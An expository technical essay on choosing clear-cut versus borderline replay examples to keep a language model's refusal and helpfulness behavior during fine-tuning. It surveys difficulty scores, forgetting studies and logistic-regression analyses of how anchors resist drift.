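# Clear-Cut and Borderline Examples as Anchors for Preserving Learned Behavior

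## What it means to preserve a decision boundary

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to adapt it to a narrower job, usually on a fairly small set of new examples. This can damage behavior the model already had, so developers often mix in some old examples as a precaution. How to choose those old examples is still an open question, and it is pressing when safety behavior is at risk and there is room for only a few.

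Suppose a bank has a language model that refuses to help with fraud but answers questions about preventing it. The model won't write a fake invoice meant to get past an accounts department, but it will explain how accounts departments spot fake invoices. The bank wants to preserve both behaviors while fine-tuning the model on several thousand harmless exchanges about mortgages, none of which mentions fraud. Its engineers can reuse 100 old examples. They could choose clear-cut cases, such as a request for a phishing email aimed at pensioners or a request for the number to call after falling for a scam; borderline cases, such as a request for a convincing scam letter to use in staff training; or a mix of the two.

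The choice of examples can matter even when there are few of them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) mixed 100 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the resulting models for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.84 with randomly selected ones, and 1.39 (from a single run) with the best of their selection rules.

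### Fine-tuning, forgetting and replay

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and fine-tuning adjusts them so that the answers in the new data become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the original weights as θ and look for the change Δθ that minimizes

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

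where sᵢ is the standing instruction in the i-th new example, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the answer the developer wants. The sum runs over the new data only. For the bank, no term in it concerns fraud, so a change that weakens the refusal of fraud costs nothing as far as the objective goes.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier behavior during later training. In *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016) trained an image network to read handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy, then trained it further on a second collection of digit images. Its accuracy on the handwritten digits fell to 59.9%.

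Replay means training a model on old examples while it learns something new. The stored old examples are called the replay buffer. For example, in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) shuffle a fixed buffer of 500 examples into every 5,000 new ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) writes the total loss with replay as L_downstream + λ·L_replay, where L_downstream is the loss on the new task, L_replay penalizes changed predictions on old data, and λ sets how heavily the old data count.

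An anchor, as used here, is an example of existing behavior that developers include in later training so that the model keeps the behavior. *Using Hindsight to Anchor Past Knowledge in Continual Learning* (2020) uses the word for artificial inputs at which a network's predictions should stay the same. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing outputs of the original, unmodified model into training to "anchor" its conversational ability.

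### Where the boundary of a language model lies

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model is evenly split between two behaviors, here refusing and answering. An image classifier gives a probability for each class, so its boundary is easy to locate. A language model produces text, and it may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. We can instead sample many responses to an input x and let p(x) be the share that are refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) likewise treats refusal as a probability between 0 and 1. The boundary lies where p(x) is one half. A clear-cut example is an input far from the boundary, with p(x) close to 0 or 1. A borderline example is an input near it, where a small change in the model or the wording would change the behavior.

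Any cut-off between clear-cut and borderline prompts is a convention. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled 25 outputs per prompt, counted a prompt as consistent if at least 80% of the outputs agreed, and discarded the other prompts. The estimated rate of a behavior is imprecise, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points for 20 samples from an evenly split model. The rate also depends on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, so a boundary is defined only for a given temperature.

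Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gives some indication of how much of the input space is borderline. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four fairly small models, 20 times each at several temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer). The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, about nine in ten copyright requests were unstable, while no self-harm requests were.

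Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four larger models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including fraud, and reported that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil interprets this as evidence of sharp transitions, but it is partly a result of using only three wordings of each request. The share refused will nearly always be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so the middle band stays empty whatever the model does. The number of requests with mixed results is a safer measure, and it ranged from 18 of the 300 for Llama 3.1 405B to 75 for GPT-5.2. On this evidence, all but a noticeable minority of requests are clear-cut.

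Gondil's data also show that examples picked by eye as borderline may not be borderline for the model. The requests that Gondil had written to be borderline drew a refusal only 0.3% of the time. Behavior was mixed one level higher, among requests labelled "likely harmful", which drew a refusal 57% of the time. The bank's scam letter for staff training may likewise look like a hard case to a person but be an easy one for the model, and the only way to find out is to sample the model's responses.

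The model's boundary may differ from the one its developers want. In López-Ávila and colleagues' account, the intended policy is a sharp rule to refuse a prompt x if it belongs to a harmful set H and answer otherwise, and the trained model's refusal rate only approximates that rule. They make the intended boundary concrete with boundary pairs, which are two prompts that share a topic and differ in the one respect that should change the behavior. The two invoice requests are such a pair. Their wording is similar, yet the model may be nearly certain about both, so similar wording doesn't show that the model is close to an even split between refusing and answering. Mistakes are concentrated where the model's boundary differs from the intended one. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) locates harmless prompts at risk of wrongful refusal near the border between harmless and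 harmful prompts in the model's internal representations.

### Preserving is a different task from learning

Much of the theory about choosing examples concerns learning. In active learning, where an algorithm picks examples for people to label, a good example is one whose label adds information. The bank, by contrast, already has the behavior it wants, and its engineers can get the label for any old input by running the original model on it. Jung and colleagues stated the goal in 2016: "The decision boundaries should be unchanged". Formally, for every old input x, the new network's output F(x; θ_new) should stay close to F(x; θ_old).

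The last layer of an image network draws the decision boundary. Even if that layer is frozen, changes in the layers beneath it can move an old image's features to the wrong side of the boundary. Jung and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changes in the features that feed the last layer. Accuracy on handwriting then stayed at 97.4%, but accuracy on the new digits was 83.8% instead of 87.8%.

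*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) records the original network's responses to the new task's images and uses them as labels, so it needs no old data or human labeling to preserve the old behavior. In the experiments of *Forgetting in Language Models*, replaying text that the model itself had generated was enough to eliminate forgetting of earlier tasks. Training a model on text it would have produced anyway also changes its behavior little. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on its own answers to ordinary questions and saw far less safety loss than with human-written answers to the same questions.

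Since the labels take no extra work to obtain, anchors differ mostly in where they lie in the input space. In *InstructReplay* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on new facts with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. Applying the penalty to text from the new domain barely helped, and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, still fell by 43 points. Applying the same kind of penalty to the model's own answers to general instructions recovered almost all of the loss.

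An anchor is meant to resist change, so its usefulness depends on what would have happened without it. An input that the original model refuses 99.9% of the time is nearly useless in active learning, because its label is no surprise. As an anchor, it could be very useful if the mortgage data would otherwise have wiped out that refusal. If the refusal would have survived anyway, the input wastes a place in the buffer. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found that image networks rarely forgot the examples they had learned early, with or without replay, and easy cases are often learned early. Results from active learning therefore don't carry over to anchors without a separate argument about forgetting.

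Preservation also keeps the original model's faults. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that a base model may already comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, and an anchor that copies its behavior on those requests will preserve the errors.

### Three ways to lose a behavior

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of harmless instructions, then tested them on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, the share of responses with the worst possible harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Adding safety examples only partly reversed the increase. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21.8% with 250 safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000. Both models are long out of date, and newer measurements vary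 considerably with the model and the task.

A single rate of that kind can hide quite different changes. The mildest is a small shift of the boundary. *DataShield* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B's internal activations before and after harmless fine-tuning, and describes what looks like such a shift. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but the model's tendency to comply increased. After a shift like this, the bank's model would still refuse the phishing email but might write the fake invoice if the user called it a test.

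A whole region of behavior can also disappear. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions and then gave them safety questions. Some of the Qwen models replied with a single character. That is neither a refusal nor help, so it makes little sense to ask which way the boundary moved. (An automated safety judge nonetheless marked many of these replies as unsafe, which means that a harmfulness score can mistake this kind of collapse for a shift.)

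The behavior can also survive in one topic and fail in another. Qi and colleagues found that malware, economic harm, fraud and deception, and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories, in both of their models and with every harmless dataset they tried. They suspected an imbalance in the original safety data or in the pre-training text, but did not determine which. A good average across topics would therefore give the bank little reassurance.

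Borderline examples are the obvious anchors for preventing a small shift in the boundary. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, apply this idea to image classifiers by holding the network's outputs steady at a few "memorable" old examples, which they describe as close to the decision boundary. A toy model that places all requests on one scale x shows the advantage. Let the refusal probability be 1/(1 + e^(−s(x−c))), where c is the position of the boundary and s its steepness. If s = 1 and fine-tuning moves c up by half a unit, the refusal rate at the old boundary drops from 50% to 38%. Five units above the old boundary, it drops only from 99.3% to 98.9%, a change too small to add much to a penalty on altered outputs.

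If s falls to zero while c stays fixed, the model refuses half of all requests whatever they contain. It still meets the 50% target of an anchor exactly on the boundary, and it misses the targets of anchors slightly to either side by only a little. But the probability of refusal on the clear-cut anchor drops from 99.3% to 50%. This suggests that clear-cut anchors protect against the loss of a whole region. Real models have far more than two adjustable numbers, so both suggestions are hypotheses that experiments have to test.

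To prevent uneven loss, how well the anchors cover the different kinds of input may matter more than their distance from the boundary. An example of refusing a malware request probably wouldn't do much to preserve refusals of fraud, however well placed it is within its own topic. Covering many kinds of input quickly leaves few anchors for each. If the bank wanted to protect both refusals and answers in all 11 of Qi and colleagues' categories, its 100 anchors would allow four or five for each side of each category, and it would still have to decide whether those should be clear-cut or borderline.

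## How examples are scored as clear-cut or borderline

To fill those four or five places, the bank's engineers need to measure how clear-cut each old request is. Researchers developed most of the available scores for image classifiers, usually to shrink a training set, find labeling errors or decide which images people should label, and rarely to choose anchors.

### Scores for image classifiers

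Here, p_c(x) is the probability that a classifier assigns to class c for an image x, y is the label, φ(x) is the features the network computes from the image, and μ is the average of those features over the class. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and f_e is the network after epoch e of E.

| Score | Formula | What it needs | Clear-cut end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | highest p_c(x) minus second highest | the finished model | large |
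| Entropy | −Σ p_c(x) log p_c(x), summed over classes | the finished model | small |
| Distance to class center | ‖φ(x) − μ‖ | features and labels | small, as a rule |
| Herding | at step k, add the x that minimizes ‖μ − (φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₖ₋₁) + φ(x))/k‖ | features and labels | none: it builds a set |
| Learning speed | share of the E epochs in which f_e(x) = y | labels and a record of every epoch | large |
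| Early error norm (EL2N) | ‖p(x) − y‖, averaged over several runs | labels and several short training runs | small |
| Forgetting events | number of times the prediction goes from right to wrong | labels and a full training record | zero |

Margin and entropy can be computed without a label. With two classes they always rank examples in the same order, but with three they may not. An image with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.69, while one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a margin of 0.1 and an entropy of 1.09, so the first is more borderline by margin and the second by entropy. Some papers define "margin" differently. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any wrong class. A confident mistake has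 a large negative margin by this definition, but a large positive one by the table's formula, which makes it look clear-cut.

Distance to the class center measures how typical an example is, without reference to any boundary. Herding uses the same features but selects examples so that their average is close to the class average, which means an example's value depends on what is already in the set. Suppose a class has three images with a single feature, at 0, 2 and 7. The center is 3. Ranking by distance gives 2, then 0, then 7. Herding also starts with 2 but then takes 7, because the average of 2 and 7 is 4.5, which is closer to 3 than the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to choose a small subset that can stand in for a full dataset, points out that both methods depend heavily on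 the features.

The remaining scores come from the training history. Hacohen and Tuytelaars, who use learning speed to predict forgetting, record whether the network classifies each example correctly in each epoch, which adds almost no computation to training. Toneva and colleagues count forgetting events, in which the network misclassifies an example it previously classified correctly. These events occur within a single training run on one dataset, so they differ from the loss of behavior during later training. Toneva and colleagues treat an example that the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often. The count can't distinguish among examples with no forgetting events, which included 15,628 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, across all five runs.

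Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced EL2N, which they average over ten training runs, a few epochs into each. The label enters as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes the score for a single run works out as √2·(1 − p_y(x)), which is 0 for a confident correct answer, 0.71 on the decision boundary and 1.41 for a confident wrong answer. The highest scores therefore belong to examples on which the network contradicts the label, and the borderline ones sit in the middle. (Moser and colleagues give the formula with the norm squared. That leaves the order within one run unchanged, but it can change the order of the averages.)

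A developer who has only the finished model can't compute any of the last three scores. The bank's engineers would have to repeat the original training, which is infeasible for a large language model, or train a substitute model and hope that the same examples are easy for it.

### Equivalents for language models

The refusal rate p(x), estimated from repeated samples, can replace the class probability. With only two behaviors, the margin becomes |2p(x) − 1|. Larsen used a related index, the share of a prompt's 20 responses that fall into the most common category, and called the prompt unstable if the share was below 0.8. The two measures can give different results. One copyright request received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. Its index of 0.55 makes it very unstable, but its refusal rate is only 10% because the responses varied mostly between partial and full answers.

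Larsen also checked how often a single response matched the verdict from many. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures overstate how reliable a single response is, because most prompts are clear-cut and any one response to them is enough. A single response cannot show that a prompt is borderline. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a study of refusals at high temperatures, took ten samples per prompt and had three judges decide by majority vote whether each sample was a refusal.

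The judges, usually other language models, also introduce errors. Larsen's two judges gave the same verdict on 89.1% of responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Switching judges changed the share of prompts with mixed results on Llama from 32% to 27.3%. Disagreement between judges could be used to score borderline cases, but it depends more on the response than on the request. For example, judges might disagree about an evasive reply even if the model gives that same reply 20 times out of 20.

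Boundary pairs have a formal counterpart in active learning. Moser and colleagues describe "contrastive" pairs, two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ whose features are closer together than a small threshold ε but for which the model's output probabilities differ sharply. The model's boundary must therefore run between them. A pair that a person has written, such as the two invoice requests, may not meet these conditions.

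Embedding distance takes the least compute of the four. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Pham and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the safety examples in each harm category to get a center v, then scored each example by its cosine similarity to the center, E(d)·v / (‖E(d)‖‖v‖), where E(d) is the embedding of the request together with its response. The embeddings came from Sentence-BERT, a small separate model, so the score didn't depend on the Llama 2 model they were fine-tuning. It can therefore be used to find a typical fraud request, but not to determine whether Llama 2 is close to answering it.

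### Four meanings of "borderline"

Suppose the bank's policy is to help with the request for a convincing scam letter to use in staff training. Someone could call this request borderline for four different reasons.

One reason an example can be borderline is that the model is uncertain how to respond. For example, when asked 20 times to write the same letter, it refuses 9 times and writes it 11 times. Refusal rate, margin and entropy all measure this uncertainty.

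An example can also be borderline because people disagree about the right answer, even if the model answers consistently. Of five reviewers, three might write the letter and two might refuse because an employee could send it to real customers. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) compared human agreement on a language task with the average probability a model gave to the correct label during training, and with how much that probability varied between epochs. Low average probability often coincided with human disagreement. Once the average was known, the variation added little information, so it is a poor guide to whether people disagree.

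The request may also only resemble those the bank wants refused. "Convincing" and "scam letter" appear in many real fraud attempts, so the request's embedding may well lie near the center of the fraud category. Pham and colleagues quote a plainer case from XSTest, a test set for over-refusal: "How can I kill a Python process?" Any programmer would see that this is harmless, and a good model would answer it. Embeddings can reflect such similarities in wording whether or not they affect the model's behavior.

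Finally, the label may be wrong. Perhaps a contractor skimmed the request and stored it with a refusal. If the model would write the letter with probability 0.97, the margin is 0.94 and the request looks clear-cut. But the error norm against the stored refusal is 1.37, close to its maximum, which makes the same request look extremely hard. Using the request and its stored refusal as an anchor would train the model to break the bank's policy.

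Wrong labels are common among the examples that label-based scores rate as hardest. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the most frequently forgotten images had changed labels, and every image with a changed label was forgotten at least once during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues used low average probability to flag suspect labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentence-completion puzzles. When they rechecked examples by hand, 67% of the flagged ones were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. Telling a mistake from an honest difference of opinion takes more work. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain every label they gave and then judge whether each explanation supported its label. GPT-4 found the errors better than the other automatic methods they tried, but not as well as people did.

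The bank can avoid part of this problem by relabeling its old requests with whatever the original model usually does. If the engineers then compute the error norm on that finished model, the norm can't exceed 0.71, and with two behaviors it ranks requests exactly as the margin does. Relabeling keeps the original model's mistakes, but it removes examples whose labels contradict the model's confident predictions. In image studies, such examples make up the highest EL2N scores, which is one reason to be careful about applying those studies to anchors.

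### How far the scores agree

Scores meant to measure the same thing can select very different examples. In *Useful to Whom?*, Liu, Yin and Han (2026) chose easy images from ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using EL2N and a version of learning speed that covers only the early epochs of a short training run. The two easy sets overlapped by about 17%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Rerunning the learning-speed score with another random seed gave an overlap of 37–41% with its earlier selection. The choice of score therefore made a large difference, but changing only the seed also changed well over half of the "easy" images.

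Other studies found much better agreement between scores. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) averaged most of their CIFAR-10 scores over 40 training runs. Every pair of scores had a rank correlation above 0.6, and a single factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) also reports high rank correlations among scores based on loss, on when a network learns an example, and on how consistently networks get the example right when it is left out of their training data.

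These results conflict less than they appear to. A correlation describes the whole dataset, while a small budget covers only the extreme end, where agreement is always weaker. If two scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, the top 5% by each score would have only about 31% of their examples in common. An overlap of 17% would correspond to a correlation of a little under 0.4. Averaging explains some of the remaining difference. Kwok and colleagues found that single runs are noisy, and that even with averages over five runs, between 5% and 20% of examples changed sides when they split the data into an easy and a hard half. Ties may also contribute. A ten-epoch run allows at most eleven values of learning speed, so many images probably share the top value and the choice among them is random.

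More runs would reduce the noise, but the scores would still measure different properties. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) tested 13 scores on eight kinds of artificially created difficulty from three groups: wrong labels, images from outside the dataset's normal range, and valid but unusual images. The ranking of the scores changed with the kind of difficulty. Randomly assigned wrong labels were fairly easy to detect. Lifelike mistakes, such as a handwritten 1 labeled 7, were harder, and so were valid but unusual images. A score that is good at finding random label errors may therefore be poor at finding unusual requests that deserve a place among the anchors.

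The scores also depend on the model. Paul and colleagues found that EL2N rankings carried over well between image networks of different depths but similar design. Liu and colleagues compared the sets of easy examples picked out using a network of that type and a vision transformer, which processes images very differently, and found an overlap of 5.6%, about what chance would give. If the bank scored its requests with a small substitute model, the scores would be most trustworthy when the substitute closely resembled the real one.

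Two scores can still lead to similar conclusions. In Liu and colleagues' selection experiments, the budget at which easy images stopped being the better choice was nearly the same for both scores on ImageNet-100 (57 and 54 images per class), despite the small overlap, but on the full ImageNet it was 42.5 for one and 34.0 for the other. Whether a result carries over has to be checked case by case, starting with what the "hard" group contained. If an experiment finds that high-EL2N images make bad anchors, the cause could be that they lie near the boundary, that they are unusual, or that many have the wrong label. Only the first cause would be a reason against filling the bank with requests that its model refuses about half the time.

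## How a single anchor resists a change in the model

The case for giving such borderline requests the bank's 100 places depends on how strongly they resist changes to the model during fine-tuning. This is difficult to work out for a language model, but takes only a few lines of algebra for logistic regression, the simplest model with a decision boundary. Much of the theory about choosing anchors starts with logistic regression.

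### The pull of one anchor

Logistic regression describes an input x by a list of features φ(x), multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the logit, s = w·φ(x). (In the earlier toy model s stood for steepness; from here on it is the logit.) The refusal probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the boundary lies at s = 0, and a large positive logit means near-certain refusal. One feature always equals 1, so its weight shifts the logit by the same amount for every input.

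Training on an anchor with target t adds the loss −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), where p is the model's current refusal probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit is p − t. This equals p − y for a hard label y, which is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, and p − p₀ for a soft target, where p₀ is the original model's refusal probability. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so the size of the gradient is the strength of the anchor's pull. The second derivative, or curvature, is p(1 − p) for both kinds of target. It measures how fast the pull builds up as the logit drifts, and it peaks at 0.25 on the boundary, where p = 0.5.

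A soft-target anchor has no pull until the model changes. Take a clear-cut anchor at s = 4.6 and a borderline one at s = 0.2, and suppose that the mortgage data lower both logits by the same amount:

| Fall in both logits | Clear-cut: refusal probability | Clear-cut: pull | Borderline: refusal probability | Borderline: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.017 | 0.310 | 0.240 |
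| 2 | 0.931 | 0.059 | 0.142 | 0.408 |
| 4 | 0.646 | 0.344 | 0.022 | 0.528 |
| 4.8 | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.010 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.198 | 0.792 | 0.003 | 0.547 |

A borderline anchor resists small drift better than a clear-cut one, which is stronger only against collapse. After the logits fall by 1, it would take about 14 clear-cut anchors to match one borderline anchor. After a fall of 6, the clear-cut anchor pulls harder, but only by a factor of 1.4. The two pull equally after a fall of 4.8, the sum of their original logits, and the same rule holds for any two anchors on the same side of the boundary. After a fall of 4.8, the model refuses the clear-cut request only 45% of the time, so a clear-cut anchor becomes the stronger of the two only after its own behavior has flipped.

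The harder the new data push, the further the model drifts. Against a constant downward push of 0.3, the borderline anchor alone would stop the drift at 1.3 and the clear-cut anchor alone at 3.8. Against a push of 0.7, the borderline anchor could never stop it, because its pull can't exceed its original refusal probability of 0.55. The clear-cut anchor would stop it at 5.5, but by then the model would have lost most of its refusal behavior, refusing the clear-cut request 29% of the time and the borderline one almost never. In practice the push usually weakens as the model learns the new data, and engineers can give the anchors more weight.

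As in the earlier toy model, clear-cut anchors have a much larger advantage when the logits shrink toward zero than when they shift together. Suppose the two anchors are at 4.6 and 0.2 on a single scale x, and the logit is s = a·x, where the steepness a starts at 1. The pull on a is then the pull on the logit multiplied by x. If a falls to zero, the pull is 2.25 from the clear-cut anchor and 0.01 from the borderline one. If a falls only slightly, the pull depends on the curvature multiplied by the squared distance, p(1 − p)x², which is 0.21 for the clear-cut anchor and 0.01 for the borderline one. This quantity peaks at x ≈ 2.4, where the model refuses about 92% of the time, so the best anchors against a gradual loss of steepness are fairly clear-cut but not extreme.

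### What a hard label does

Suppose the engineers store the borderline request with a plain refusal instead of a soft target. The gradient is then 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 before any drift. That is almost twice the pull a soft target would have after the logit fell by 1, and it fades only as the refusal probability approaches 1. The anchor therefore moves the boundary it was meant to hold in place, and the model is likely to start refusing nearby harmless requests too. On the clear-cut anchor, the same label has a pull of only 0.01.

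The engineers could also draw the label at random from the original model, storing a refusal 55% of the time. The pull then averages zero before any drift, a result that *InstructReplay* derives for the individual tokens of a language model. But each label still pulls the model toward refusal or away from it. If the engineers draw one label for each of ten such anchors, the net pull has a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is about the combined pull of six or seven soft-target anchors after a fall of 1.

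A balanced pair avoids most of the problem. If one anchor at x = 0.2 has a refusal and another at x = −0.2 has an answer, their gradients are −0.45 and +0.45. These cancel in the overall shift, so the boundary stays where it was. But their contributions to the gradient for the steepness a add up to −0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × (−0.2) = −0.18, so training increases a. Once a reaches 10, the model refuses the first request 88% of the time, up from 55%, and the second 12% of the time, down from 45%. This suits a bank that wants a sharp rule, but not one that wants to keep exactly the old behavior.

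With more than one feature, the balance also depends on how the two inputs differ. Their combined gradient is −0.45(φ₁ − φ₂), so training makes the model rely more on whatever features distinguish them. If the refused request is about invoices and the answered one is about passwords, the model learns to treat invoices as a reason to refuse. Boundary pairs limit this side effect because their members differ in little besides the feature that should decide the response. But if the model is already certain about both members of a pair, a hard label has little effect on either.

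### Covering the length of the boundary

A single scale has only one boundary point. Suppose we add a second feature, so that x₁ measures how harmful a request is and x₂ measures its topic, from invoices at 0 to identity theft at 6. If the original model has s = x₁, its boundary is the line x₁ = 0, which runs through every topic.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the logit to x₁ − 0.5x₂, which tilts the line. The refusal probability of a mildly harmful identity-theft request at (1, 6) falls from 73% to 12%. Neither a borderline invoice anchor at (0, 0) nor a clear-cut one at (4.6, 0) pulls against this change, because their logits stay the same. Among identity-theft requests, a borderline anchor at (0, 6) pulls with a strength of 0.45 and a clear-cut one at (4.6, 6) with a strength of 0.16. In this example, an anchor resists the change only if it is about identity theft, and it resists more strongly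 if it is near the boundary.

The gradient with respect to the weights is (p − p₀)φ(x), so one training step of size η on an anchor x changes the logit of another input x′ by η(p₀ − p) φ(x)·φ(x′). If the two inputs share few features, φ(x)·φ(x′) is small and the anchor has little effect on x′. This is the reason for the earlier suspicion that a malware refusal wouldn't do much to preserve refusals of fraud.

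Each soft target gives one equation, w·φ(x) = s₀, so we can count how many anchors a model needs. A model with two features and a shift has three weights, so three anchors determine it, provided their equations are independent. Two borderline anchors at different topics fix the boundary line. If both lie exactly on it, multiplying all the weights by any number leaves their logits at 0, so even this small model needs its third anchor off the line to fix the steepness.

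By the same count, a model with thousands of features would need thousands of anchors to keep every direction from changing. But fine-tuning may disturb only a few of those directions. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026), the damage is concentrated in a small set of directions that can be calculated before the new training begins. On Split-CIFAR-100, where a network learns 100 classes of photographs in stages, a penalty on 100 such directions scored 39.9%, while the much broader penalty of *Learning without Forgetting* scored 39.8%. If something similar is true of the bank's model, 100 anchors might be enough, but only if they cover the directions that mortgage training disturbs.

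### Support vectors

The classical argument for storing borderline examples comes from support vector machines. These classifiers choose the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example on either side. Only the nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Deleting any of the others and retraining would give the same boundary.

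Ordinary training has a similar tendency. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that logistic regression with hard labels approaches the maximum-margin boundary if some straight boundary can separate the classes. This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. A correctly classified example far from the boundary has a pull of about e^(−|s|), where s is its logit, and the logits keep growing roughly in proportion to log t, where t is the number of training steps. The pull of the nearest examples therefore falls like 1/t, while the pull of examples twice as far away falls like 1/t². After 1,000 steps, the nearest examples pull about 1,000 times harder than those twice as far away, so they alone set the direction of further training.

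This supports borderline anchors less than it may seem to. Training on hard labels leads to the maximum-margin boundary of the stored examples, which may differ from the boundary the bank is meant to preserve. If the nearest stored refusal is at x = 1 and the nearest stored answer is at x = −3, the maximum-margin boundary is at −1, even if the old one was at 0. Convergence is also extremely slow. Between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, the loss falls by a factor of about 100, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, so it falls by only 40%. A fine-tuning run may last a few hundred steps. Soudry and colleagues add that other training algorithms, including the widely used Adam, have a different bias.

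Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, extended the analysis to a sequence of tasks. In their account, each hard-labeled example is a constraint, y(w·x) ≥ 1, with y equal to +1 or −1. Learning a new task under a weak penalty on weight changes moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies all the new constraints, and the model forgets when that point violates an old one. An anchor adds its old constraint to the new ones. For a clear-cut anchor, y(w·x) is well above 1, so the anchor has no effect until a large change in the weights brings that value down to 1.

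Evron and colleagues also constructed task sequences in which, without any anchors, forgetting stays close to its theoretical maximum, even though a single set of weights would solve every task. Penalties that protect weights according to the Fisher information, which for logistic regression comes from the same curvature p(1 − p), don't necessarily prevent this. If the tasks keep recurring, in a cycle or at random, the weights do converge to a solution for all of them.

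### Choosing anchors by curvature

Keeping the weights close to their old values is an indirect way to preserve behavior, because a small change in some weights can alter the outputs a great deal. Function-space regularization penalizes changes in the outputs themselves at selected inputs, as soft-target anchors do. Pan and colleagues pick their "memorable" inputs by curvature. After each task, they run the finished network on every training example, compute p(1 − p) or its equivalent for more classes, and keep the examples with the highest values. During the next task they minimize

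N·L_new + (τ/2) Σ (m − m₀)ᵀ K⁻¹ (m − m₀),

where L_new is the average loss on the N new examples, m holds the network's current probabilities at one old task's anchors and m₀ its earlier ones. The sum runs over the old tasks, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix K estimates how far the outputs at different anchors vary together, so that the penalty takes account of overlap between them.

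In one experiment, a network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then five more groups of ten classes. With memories of ten examples, it averaged 70% accuracy when the examples were high-curvature and 45% when they were random. The advantage was smaller with larger memories. On a sequence of scrambled-digit tasks with 200 examples, the averages were 94.9% for high-curvature examples and 94.6% for random ones. These results are evidence for borderline anchors when the memory is very small, but Pan and colleagues did not test a set of examples chosen to be clear-cut.

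Their penalty squares differences between probabilities, so its gradient contains an extra factor p(1 − p), evaluated at the current weights. Leaving K aside, after a fall of 6 in the worked example, this factor would reduce the borderline anchor's pull from 0.55 to less than 0.002, and the clear-cut anchor's from 0.79 to 0.13. Borderline anchors would thus exert almost no pull after a collapse under this penalty, but would still pull strongly under the cross-entropy loss.

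Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, supplied a reason for choosing by curvature. Let w* be the original weights, h(s) the probability for a logit s, and sᵢ(w) the logit of old example i under weights w. Suppose the original training minimized the usual loss plus (δ/2)‖w‖². Their method trains on old inputs with soft targets and adds (δ/2)‖w − w*‖². If it uses every old input, the gradient is

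Σ φᵢ[h(sᵢ(w)) − h(sᵢ(w*))] + δ(w − w*).

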